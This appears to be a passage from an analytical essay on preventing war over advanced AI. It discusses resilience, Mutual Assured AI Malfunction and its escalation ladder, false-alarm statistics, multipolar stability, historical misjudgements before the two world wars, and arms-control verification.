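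Resilience might mean spreading data centres across many sites, storing spare copies of important models and making sure that ports and power grids could run without their usual software. If a country had ten equal sites and an attack destroyed two, it would lose only 20 per cent of its capacity. In the earlier game about secret weapons programmes, the leader had no reason to attack if an attack would delay its rival by only one year. Resilience shortens the delay, so it protects a country even from a rival that has badly misjudged that country's progress.

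Resilience could also make falling behind less frightening. A country that could withstand the first attacks by a better AI would have time to learn from them and respond, so it would have less reason to strike early. Jackson, writing for RAND in 2026, thinks resilience could even let countries that lose the race to build the best AI do better than those that win it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

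Resilience is expensive, since spare capacity earns little in normal times and training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place. Every extra copy of a model also gives spies another chance to steal it. An AI industry that could survive a foreign attack might be harder for its own government to shut down if a system escaped control. And a country that became almost invulnerable could alarm its rivals, who might wonder whether it was preparing to attack them.

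Neither nuclear retaliation nor resilience would stop countries from racing. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to build AGI would gain so much that rival countries would release unsafe systems to get there first. It also claims that this makes mutual destruction irrelevant, which assumes that AGI could overcome nuclear weapons. But a government might race even if it was sure that its nuclear forces were safe. The threat of retaliation also would not deter an AI that had escaped control, or a terrorist group that used AI to make a biological weapon. Fearon worries more about such a group than about a disarming strike.

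Countries without nuclear weapons have much less protection. Fearon thinks AI could help an attacker take territory from them, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though he expects AI to help defenders more overall. If one of these countries underestimated its neighbour's AI, it could lose a war it had expected to win, and it could not threaten the neighbour's cities with nuclear attack. An ally might make that threat for it, but would be risking its own cities to defend another country's territory. If the country tried to build its own bomb instead, it would risk the kind of preventive attack that Monteiro describes.

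## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

Nuclear weapons can deter a rival from attacking, but they do not stop it from training a better AI model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to deter states from trying to dominate others with AI. Rivals would sabotage any such project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other.

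Other states would have a reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to overpower them or lose control of it and endanger them all. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure them much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that such promises from the United States would comfort Russia.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a description of current relations between the AI powers and as a regime they should strengthen. The description looks doubtful so far. Hendrycks and Schmidt's TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as a future default. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. In 2026 Mazarr wrote that American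 officials assumed they could stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat. States may be sabotaging one another in secret, but a threat cannot deter a state that hasn't noticed it.

### From espionage to air strikes

The possible responses to a rival's project form an escalation ladder:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
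3. open cyberattacks
4. physical strikes on data centres or their power supply
5. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

A state would start with milder measures and escalate only if the rival carried on. Each step would show how seriously the state took the danger and give the rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make accidents less likely. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, so that nobody bombed a data centre that only ran chatbots. They would build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and let one another check what the largest projects were doing. They would also avoid burying or armouring their projects, because a project that nobody could sabotage would look like a bid for dominance.

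This last measure is the opposite of the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. Spare sites and hidden copies protect a country from a mistaken attack, but they also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on. Mueller points out in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a state cannot maximise both its protection and its vulnerability. It would be especially hard to keep AI projects deliberately vulnerable in the United States, where private companies own most of the AI industry and many sites could replace one another.

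### Acting on an alarm

A nuclear power that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike can wait to retaliate until warheads explode, when the attack is beyond doubt. A saboteur has to act before its rival has superintelligence, because a rival that already had it might be able to block the sabotage. The saboteur must therefore rely on an estimate of how close the rival is. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than with retaliation. Under MAIM, a wrong estimate could lead to an attack on a harmless project or allow a dangerous one to succeed.

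Such alarms might often be false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each time a government checks on its rival, there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is crossing the threshold. The government's warning system catches 90 per cent of real crossings, but it also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. In 2,000 checks, the rival would be crossing the threshold in 100 and not in the other 1,900. The system would raise 90 true alarms and 190 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be true.

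It would also miss 10 real crossings. If superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, the country could lose its independence after a single miss and might get no second chance. The government could miss fewer crossings by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then launch more mistaken attacks. The table compares several policies, assuming that every attack costs the same whether or not it was justified, and that an attack on a real crossing always succeeds.

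| When the government attacks | Crossings stopped | Crossings missed | Mistaken attacks | Share of attacks that are justified | Best policy if a missed crossing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 0 | None made | Less than 1.3 times as much as an attack |
| Only on strong evidence | 60 | 40 | 19 | 76% | 1.3 to 6.7 times as much |
| On the evidence in the example | 90 | 10 | 190 | 32% | 6.7 to 49 times as much |
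| On weak evidence | 98 | 2 | 570 | 15% | More than 49 times as much |

Attacking on weak evidence instead of strong evidence prevents 38 misses but causes 551 more mistaken attacks. A government that thought a miss was 50 times as bad as an attack would still prefer to act on weak evidence, even though 85 per cent of its attacks would then hit a rival that had not crossed the threshold.

The ratio can be that high because a miss would be terrible or because an attack would have little downside for the attacker. Bombing a nuclear power always has a serious downside, but an untraceable cyberattack may have almost none. Mueller notes that when an attack has little downside, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. False alarms would therefore lead most often to attacks low on the ladder, and the victim might respond with something more severe.

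A second warning system would reduce mistaken attacks. If the government attacked only when two independent systems of the same quality agreed, 81 per cent of its attacks would be justified, though it would miss 19 in every 100 crossings instead of 10. But two teams of analysts studying the same satellite pictures are not independent, and confirmation takes time. Governments would also check repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely. If one system checked every month and its errors were independent, a rival that never approached the threshold would have a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year.

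### Seeing the project in time

Real warning systems could easily be worse than the one in the example. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, argues that the things states can observe most easily, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable signs of progress towards superintelligence. A country that stockpiled chips might only be preparing a national cloud computing service. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and a foreign intelligence service would have to watch them all.

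Monitoring a rival's AI project can make matters worse, because a spy who monitors the project can also steal from it, and the state being spied on cannot easily tell which the spy intends. States also have a reason to spread false information that understates their AI's capabilities, since a project that seems weak is less likely to attract sabotage. If a rival discovered the deception, it would have reason to distrust every later reassuring report.

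Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither is close to superintelligence, as long as one government believes that the other thinks it is close.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Known limits, warnings and inspections would give a frightened government other options before it resorted to war. Intelligence agencies would spy on foreign AI projects in any case.

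This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that the alarms would be accurate enough to act on. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Arnold. Outsiders overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models and learned how good its unreleased models were when the company chose to publish the results. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspecting data centres to reduce the errors, but the rivals would have to agree to the inspections first.

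### Drawing the line

The clearest example of an intolerable project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that this threshold comes very late. A fleet of AI programmers doing acceptable work could switch to improving AI, and a government might have little time to notice before its rival gained a decisive weapon.

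The line is also blurred because companies automate research gradually. The share of Google DeepMind's code changes that needed human help, about 88 per cent in the autumn of 2026, could fall to 60 per cent, then 30, then 5, without any single step looking like an act of aggression. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may keep growing after training as people build better tools around it.

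Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, though the rival would probably treat this as blackmail. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could tell far more accurately whether this line had been crossed, but they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI and have to decide what to do about the enormous data centres that already exist.

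Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no country has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time for warnings. If that time proved too short, inspections could support a line drawn earlier.

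The power grid is an imperfect comparison. A state does not shut down a foreign grid by gradually improving its own software, so a government can stay clear of the vague limit if it wants to. But an AI company might drift into fully automated research without its government deciding anything, and two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it had. Governments could also misjudge a vague limit, because each has to guess where its rival's limit lies as well as how its own progress looks from abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't need a precise line, but both sides do need to recognise when the line has been crossed, and their reply leaves that in doubt.

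### How long sabotage lasts

A nuclear warhead that reaches a city will destroy it, but nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries down but didn't stop either.

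To prevent dominance, sabotage has to delay the leader by about as long as its lead. A state that is eight months ahead and loses four months to sabotage is still four months ahead, and it has a grievance. Some delays could be very short, since a data centre the size of Horinger could in principle retrain a typical Claude model of 2026 within about five weeks. A developer that kept its code, its data and one large site could repeat a lost training run fairly quickly, although it would have less computing power for its other research.

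Doubts about sabotage should also make governments less willing to attack. If sabotage worked only half the time, every threshold in the last column of the table would double. A government would then attack on weak evidence only if a missed crossing were at least 97 times as bad as an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be effective for now. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take time and money away from research. They also argue that MAIM only has to give states some years to move to a more reliable arrangement.

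Their reply is stronger on attribution, the victim's ability to work out who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney consider this essential to nuclear deterrence, because a state must know whom to punish. MAIM does not need it, since sabotage disables the project whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. But uncertainty about the culprit creates another chance for error, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

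A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that limited visibility and unreliable sabotage make it less stable than MAD. The commenter thought neither was a serious problem while security was terrible and there were few leading data centres, but expected that states would eventually have to deal with both. The commenter also suggested that stealing a model counts as maiming a project, because it reduces the gap between the two states. Theft leaves the victim's project running, so a theft prompted by a false alarm would do less damage than a bomb. However, theft would also give a second government dangerous AI.

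### Credibility and haste

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A state that carries on at least has some chance of success.

The point is easy to express as a formula. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, superintelligence is worth G to the state that builds it, and the project costs K, then racing is worthwhile when:

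(1 − s)G > K

If success would be worth 20 times the cost of the project, sabotage must work more than 95 per cent of the time to make racing a bad bet. The threat of less reliable sabotage could deter racing only if the saboteur also threatened other harm. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and warns that adding such threats would lead to attacks outside the AI industry, which are much more likely to start a general war.

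The state doing the sabotage may be hard to deter as well. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Such a state might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a rival's better one, so a threat to strike back at its data centres would not restrain it. Heavier retaliation might deter it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they suspect that China would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

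Mazarr summarises the other objections that he and his RAND colleagues raised. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat would give states a reason to move faster. Each side would watch the other anxiously and with little information, and the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

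Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression, because the sabotage would be a response to a bid for total dominance. They expect governments to accept sabotage as legitimate once they understand the stakes. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined racer. Escalating attacks would push the racer towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If it pressed on, everyone would know its intentions were hostile.

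Sabotage could well slow a project down in this way. But if a state has to carry out its threats to have any effect, deterrence has already failed, and each attack might be a response to a false alarm. A state might harden its laboratories out of fear rather than hostility, and its rival would have trouble telling the difference. The argument about self-defence concerns who would be to blame, and does not reduce the incentive to hurry. A developer that expects sabotage when it is close to finishing has good reason to hide its progress and complete the remaining work as fast as it can.

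### What China would have to believe

Oscar Delaney of IAPS identifies three steps in the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States and gives a rough probability for each. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it does that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

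Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

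These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them matter. Lowering all three by 10 percentage points would reduce the chance that MAIM works as predicted to 15 per cent, and raising them by 10 points would increase it to 39 per cent. The 17 per cent chance of a confrontation is worrying because it means the United States would refuse to back down in two out of five cases in which China acted.

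China could misjudge the first step even with excellent spies. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China's leaders might receive an accurate description of an American project and still not see what it could do.

At the second step, China might decide not to attack because it expected to copy American models in time. It would also have to consider that a limited strike on a data centre might look like the beginning of a nuclear war. According to Delaney, China apparently has no long-range missiles that it could fire at the United States without the Americans fearing they were nuclear-armed.

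The third step depends on American leaders believing China's threat. China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. Delaney thinks that escalating gradually would show that China was serious. This works only if the Americans recognise the early attacks, and their engineers might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault.

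### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also collect the best possible intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. He considers preparing society the most important element. It includes better cybersecurity, protection for power and water supplies, and practice at running essential services when the usual systems fail.

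Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM would make first strikes part of the system. Under his plan, a government that received a worrying report would strengthen its defences instead of preparing to attack, so a false alarm would waste money but not start a war.

A policy of never attacking would miss all 100 crossings in the earlier illustration, and it is the best policy only if a miss does less than 1.3 times as much harm as an attack. Resilience helps by reducing the harm from a miss. A country with secure nuclear forces, working infrastructure and AI nearly as good as its rival's could survive discovering that the rival had moved ahead. If attacking meant a serious risk of nuclear war, a miss could do great harm and still be less dangerous than an attack.

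The plan depends on having enough time to adapt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, reaching some fields long before others, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. The acceleration Amodei described in 2026 makes this gradual path look less likely, although factories and weapons tests still take time. A jump that made existing defences useless within months would be far more dangerous for a country that had given up sabotage.

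Mazarr acknowledges that the United States and China do not trust each other enough for promises alone to work, and sees the commitments as a basis for further measures. His advice to keep up with the other side could also undermine the commitments, because China may not be able to tell an American effort to stay level from an attempt to win. A government could follow most of his plan and keep the option of sabotage for cases with very strong evidence, but it could not then honestly promise never to attack.

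## More than two powers

MAIM and Mazarr's alternative both centre on the United States and China. But Russia has enough nuclear weapons to devastate either country, Britain and France have smaller arsenals, and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Any of them could misread the AI race and act on the mistake. Scholars were already arguing in 1964 about whether additional powers make war more likely.

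### Two arguments from 1964

Kenneth Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several, and took the Cold War as his example. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, gives three reasons for Waltz's view. Each superpower could retaliate after a first strike, which deterred the other from attacking. Each was strong enough to control its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Each had only one serious rival to study, whereas a government with four rivals would divide its attention and make more mistakes. Waltz (2000) also held that coalitions add uncertainty because their strength and unity are hard to estimate.

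Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. With only two camps, every quarrel is between the same enemies. Among five powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, and any state that becomes threatening may face a coalition. Deutsch and Singer also welcomed the divided attention that worried Waltz, because a government that has to watch several rivals is less likely to get into an arms race with one of them.

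Having more than two powers may dampen arms races less than it seems to. Suppose a state spends an extra $8 billion on weapons and its only rival responds by spending $4 billion. In a world of five powers, each of the other four might give that state a quarter of its attention and spend $1 billion in response. Each pair races less intensely, but the total response is still $4 billion. The total falls only if some of the four see the state as a friend or leave the response to others.

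Close attention to a rival doesn't always produce good estimates, though Waltz's argument assumes it does. American analysts in the late 1950s had one main rival to watch, yet their highest forecast of its missiles was more than 100 times too high. Deutsch and Singer's argument assumes that states keep changing partners. If five powers settle into two hostile camps, they lose the benefit of shifting partners but still have more governments that can make mistakes than a two-power system would.

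Deutsch and Singer also counted a system as stable only if "no single nation becomes dominant", according to the definition quoted in To Prove Nothing's *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), a reader's notes on their article. By that standard even a perfectly peaceful hegemony is unstable, so their argument can be used to favour five powers over two but not over one.

### Counting the assessments

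With two states, each assesses the other, which makes two assessments. In a group of n states, each assesses n − 1 others, for a total of n(n − 1) assessments. If each assessment has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false alarm about a rival's AI, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

| Number of powers | Assessments | Chance of at least one false alarm |
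|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 6 | 47% |
| 4 | 12 | 72% |
| 5 | 20 | 88% |

Real errors are correlated because allies share intelligence, analysts in different countries study the same satellite pictures, and a rumour about a breakthrough can reach every capital in a day. Suppose the four governments watching each of the five powers all rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion. There are then only five separate assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 88 to 41 per cent, but each false alarm now frightens four governments.

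Shared evidence is safer if one frightened government is enough to start a war, but independent judgement is much safer if an attack needs the support of three. Three of the four observers would wrongly agree about at least one power only about 2 per cent of the time if they judged independently, compared with 41 per cent if they all made the same mistake. An ally with its own intelligence service can therefore be a valuable check, but only if the leading state needs its help. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq despite opposition from France and Germany.

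Extra observers also make a real project harder to hide. If four governments each had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it, the chance of all four missing it would be 1 in 10,000. At least one government that detected the project would still have to act on it.

An aggressor has to guess which rivals will fight. Suppose there are five equal powers. Under the earlier lottery formula, an aggressor that has to fight the other four has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If it expects only one of them to fight, it will put its chance at 50 per cent, so it could make a disastrous mistake even if it knew every rival's strength exactly.

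### Following an ally and leaving it to others

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) examines two opposite failures that Waltz had identified in systems with several powers. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it does not think it could survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, each state leaves it to others to stop an aggressor, and nobody does so in time. When there are only two superpowers, they have less reason to do either, because neither depends on its allies and no other state is strong enough to take on its rival.

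Christensen and Snyder argue that beliefs about attack and defence determine which failure occurs. A government that expects attackers to win quickly has to rush to its ally's aid. If it expects defenders to hold out, it can wait, and may hope the others exhaust themselves. European governments got this almost exactly wrong twice, overrating attack before 1914 and defence before 1939.

In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. He wanted Germany to bring about a war while it could still cope, according to the foreign secretary's account in Roads to the Great War (2021). Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) records a similar timetable from Russia's war minister, who thought Russia and France together would be weaker than Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or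 1918. Russia's growth was real, though Moltke may have been too gloomy about what would happen after that.

Mistaken beliefs about how easily an attack would succeed helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a European war. German planners thought that France would easily break through their defences if they sent most of their army east, so they planned to defeat France first, even if the war began over the Balkans. This plan left few German troops facing Russia, so Germany depended more on Austria-Hungary's army. In July Germany gave Austria-Hungary a "blank cheque", a promise of support whatever it did to Serbia. Zagare, in *After Sarajevo*, asks why a great power would let a weaker one control such an important part of its policy. Russia feared that France would collapse within weeks, so it invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

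Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, denies that chain-ganging caused the First World War. Christensen and Snyder reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they were explaining why the war spread across the continent, not why it started. Even this narrower claim counts against a system of several powers, because a mistake by one pair of states can draw the others into war.

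In the 1930s the same powers were too slow to act. When Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia in September 1938, he would have needed most of his army to defeat the 34 Czechoslovak divisions. France would have had a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany had built only 5 per cent of its fortifications. But Britain offered no help and France did not fight. When France went to war over Poland a year later, Germany had 35 divisions available in the west instead of 8, and 11,283 bunkers instead of 517.

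The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had given way to Hitler in 1938 partly because he overestimated what German bombers could do to British cities. Stalin overestimated France, expecting it to hold out for a long time without Soviet help. When it fell in 1940, he asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Hitler could therefore take on his opponents one at a time. By 1941, Germany was getting 40 per cent of its steel from outside its 1937 borders.

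Some of these misjudgements were convenient. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be like the Somme, one of the bloodiest battles of the First World War, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder conclude that the wish to pass the buck partly drove French estimates, so better intelligence might not have changed French policy.

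### What the statistics show

Wayman thinks Waltz could be right and so could Deutsch and Singer, because Waltz was mainly discussing how power is divided among states, while Deutsch and Singer were mainly discussing how states form alliances. In the Second World War, for example, there were several great powers but only two camps. Wayman tested the two ideas separately on data from 1815 to 1965.

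Three-quarters of the wars between great powers were small when the two strongest states had more than half of the great powers' total capabilities, and three-quarters were large, including both world wars, when they had less. The periods of more evenly spread power made up 34 per cent of the time but had only 27 per cent of the wars. Wars seem to have been slightly less frequent but larger when power was spread among several states, which fits Christensen and Snyder's account of how wars spread. The pattern is based on few wars, and it weakens when the line between large and small wars, or between concentrated and more evenly spread power, is drawn elsewhere.

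The results for alliances are less consistent. In the twentieth century, looser alliances tended to come before peace, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth they tended to come before war. Wayman suggests that nineteenth-century governments may have left their alliances because they already expected trouble and wanted to keep their options open.

Even the historical estimates of power are open to dispute. Wohlforth shows that the finding that equality was peaceful in the nineteenth century but not in the twentieth depends heavily on giving Russia 18 per cent of world power before the First World War. If Russia had only 10 per cent and Germany had the other 8 points, the study's index of concentration would rise from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, close to its average of 0.250. The views of governments at the time suggest that Russia was weaker than the 18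 per cent estimate implies. Wayman used the same data, so his results may have the same problem.

Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992), in *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, studied uncertainty more directly. Their dataset, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (1995), covers nine great powers. They found that the effect of uncertainty depended on how willing leaders were to take risks, so neither 1964 theory holds for every government. Arms races, shifts in power and a rival's past behaviour also mattered. But they could not observe leaders' attitudes to risk, so they inferred them from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. They also counted militarised disputes that fell short of war.

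Bas and Schub's finding that uncertainty reduces conflict also supports Deutsch and Singer. According to Chicago Policy Review, their measure of uncertainty includes other states that might join a war and gives more weight to the powerful ones. None of these studies measured whether governments' estimates were accurate, so they cannot show whether extra powers cause more misjudgement or make leaders more careful.

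### Allies, host countries and AI

America's allies may feel they have to join any conflict with China at once (chain-ganging) if they believe the best AI could win a war within days, but they may leave the fighting to the United States (buck-passing) if they expect defences to hold. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies Christensen and Snyder's theory to these allies and expects them to have less room to hedge as the rivalry grows. Since nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence, they could easily make either mistake.

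Misjudgements can also involve countries that host chip factories or data centres. Taiwan might overestimate how far its factories oblige the United States to defend it. China might attack American-owned data centres in the Persian Gulf, thinking this safer than attacking ones in Texas, and then find that Washington saw no difference. The host country could then be at the centre of a war without having an advanced AI project of its own.

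Sabotage gives states a new reason to pass the buck. If several states fear an American superintelligence, all of them gain when one sabotages the project, but the saboteur takes most of the risk. Suppose the saboteur's expected loss from this risk is three-tenths of what each state would gain. A single rival would sabotage the project. If there were two and neither knew what the other would do, each would sometimes hold back in the hope that the other would act. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, both hold back 9 per cent of the time. With three rivals, all three hold back 16 per cent of the time.

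The result changes if sabotage carries little risk. If the expected loss were only a twentieth of the gain, as it might be for an untraceable cyberattack, the chance that all three rivals would hold back is only about 1 per cent. Additional powers could therefore make it less likely that any rival responds to a dangerous project when responding is risky, and more likely that one of them covertly attacks a harmless project after a false alarm.

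### A nuclear power that is behind in AI

Russia is the clearest example of a country with a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry. Its arsenal makes domination harder for anyone else. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of disarming China and an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming Russia, it would have only an 81 per cent chance of disarming both. Russia's ability to retaliate also doesn't depend on having a good AI model. Christensen and Snyder suggest that a world of several secure nuclear powers might resemble the 1880s, when Germany attacked no one because each of its opponents looked too well defended.

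A third arsenal makes it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasts the traditional preference for several powers with arms-control theorists' fear of more independent nuclear forces. If the United States, Russia and China each wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers could satisfy all three. Each could feel safe with fewer if it cared only about its ability to retaliate, but it might see the others' attempts to match two rivals as preparation for a first strike.

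Russia may also be more willing than China to sabotage a leading AI project. Delaney notes in an article for IAPS that Russia, unlike China, cannot compete in AI by other means. Russia would also have less to lose if the victim retaliated against Russia's AI industry, and the United States might blame China for a Russian attack. Cold War strategists used "catalytic war" to mean a war between two powers that a third sets off. Nuclear weapons may do little to prevent the first step in such a war, since Huth and colleagues found that they had no systematic effect on whether great powers started disputes.

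A third power like Russia therefore stabilises a balance based on nuclear retaliation, as long as its forces are secure, but endangers a balance based on sabotage. A country with a small, vulnerable arsenal would add less stability. Christensen and Snyder accept that such countries might have to ally with larger nuclear powers or with one another. Their allies could then face the old choice between following them into war and leaving them to fight alone.

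## Verification and transparency

Missing information causes many of the mistakes that could lead states into war over AI, and governments could supply some of it by letting rivals inspect their projects. Verification means checking that a state is doing what it says. A government can do this on its own, with satellites and spies, or it can send inspectors with the other state's agreement. Inspectors would learn far more about an AI project than satellites can, which is why governments are reluctant to admit them.

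### What an inspection gives away

Arms races are puzzling for the same reason that wars are. Two states could usually keep the same relative strength with fewer weapons and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the obstacle is the access inspectors need. With enough access, they could prove that a state isn't secretly cheating, but an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

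In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but if the monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state will do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build more weapons. The two states cannot make a deal when reassuring one requires more monitoring than the other can safely allow.

The minimum depends on how quickly a state could arm. Suppose a secret effort costs k and has a probability λ (lambda) of succeeding within a year, which would gain the state G. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ (tau). Once the cheating comes to light, the state loses S, its reward for keeping the deal. Leaving out the small discount for waiting a year, the state complies if:

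[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose the reward for complying is 1, the gain from a successful secret effort is 3, and the cost of trying is 0.1. If the effort has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a year, monitoring must have at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting it to deter it. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 71 per cent. Faster AI progress would therefore require more intrusive inspections, which governments are least willing to accept.

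Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Outside monitoring could also detect a large data centre, but not a better algorithm.

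### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The treaty had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

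Western governments learned how large the programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Satellites had photographed the buildings, but a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Iraq likewise concealed most of its biological programme, according to Coe and Vaynman, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

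The absence of inspections also made honest behaviour hard to believe. While the United States underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, Soviet officials feared an American one that had ended in 1969. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he believed the American programme still existed until he toured its sites in December 1991.

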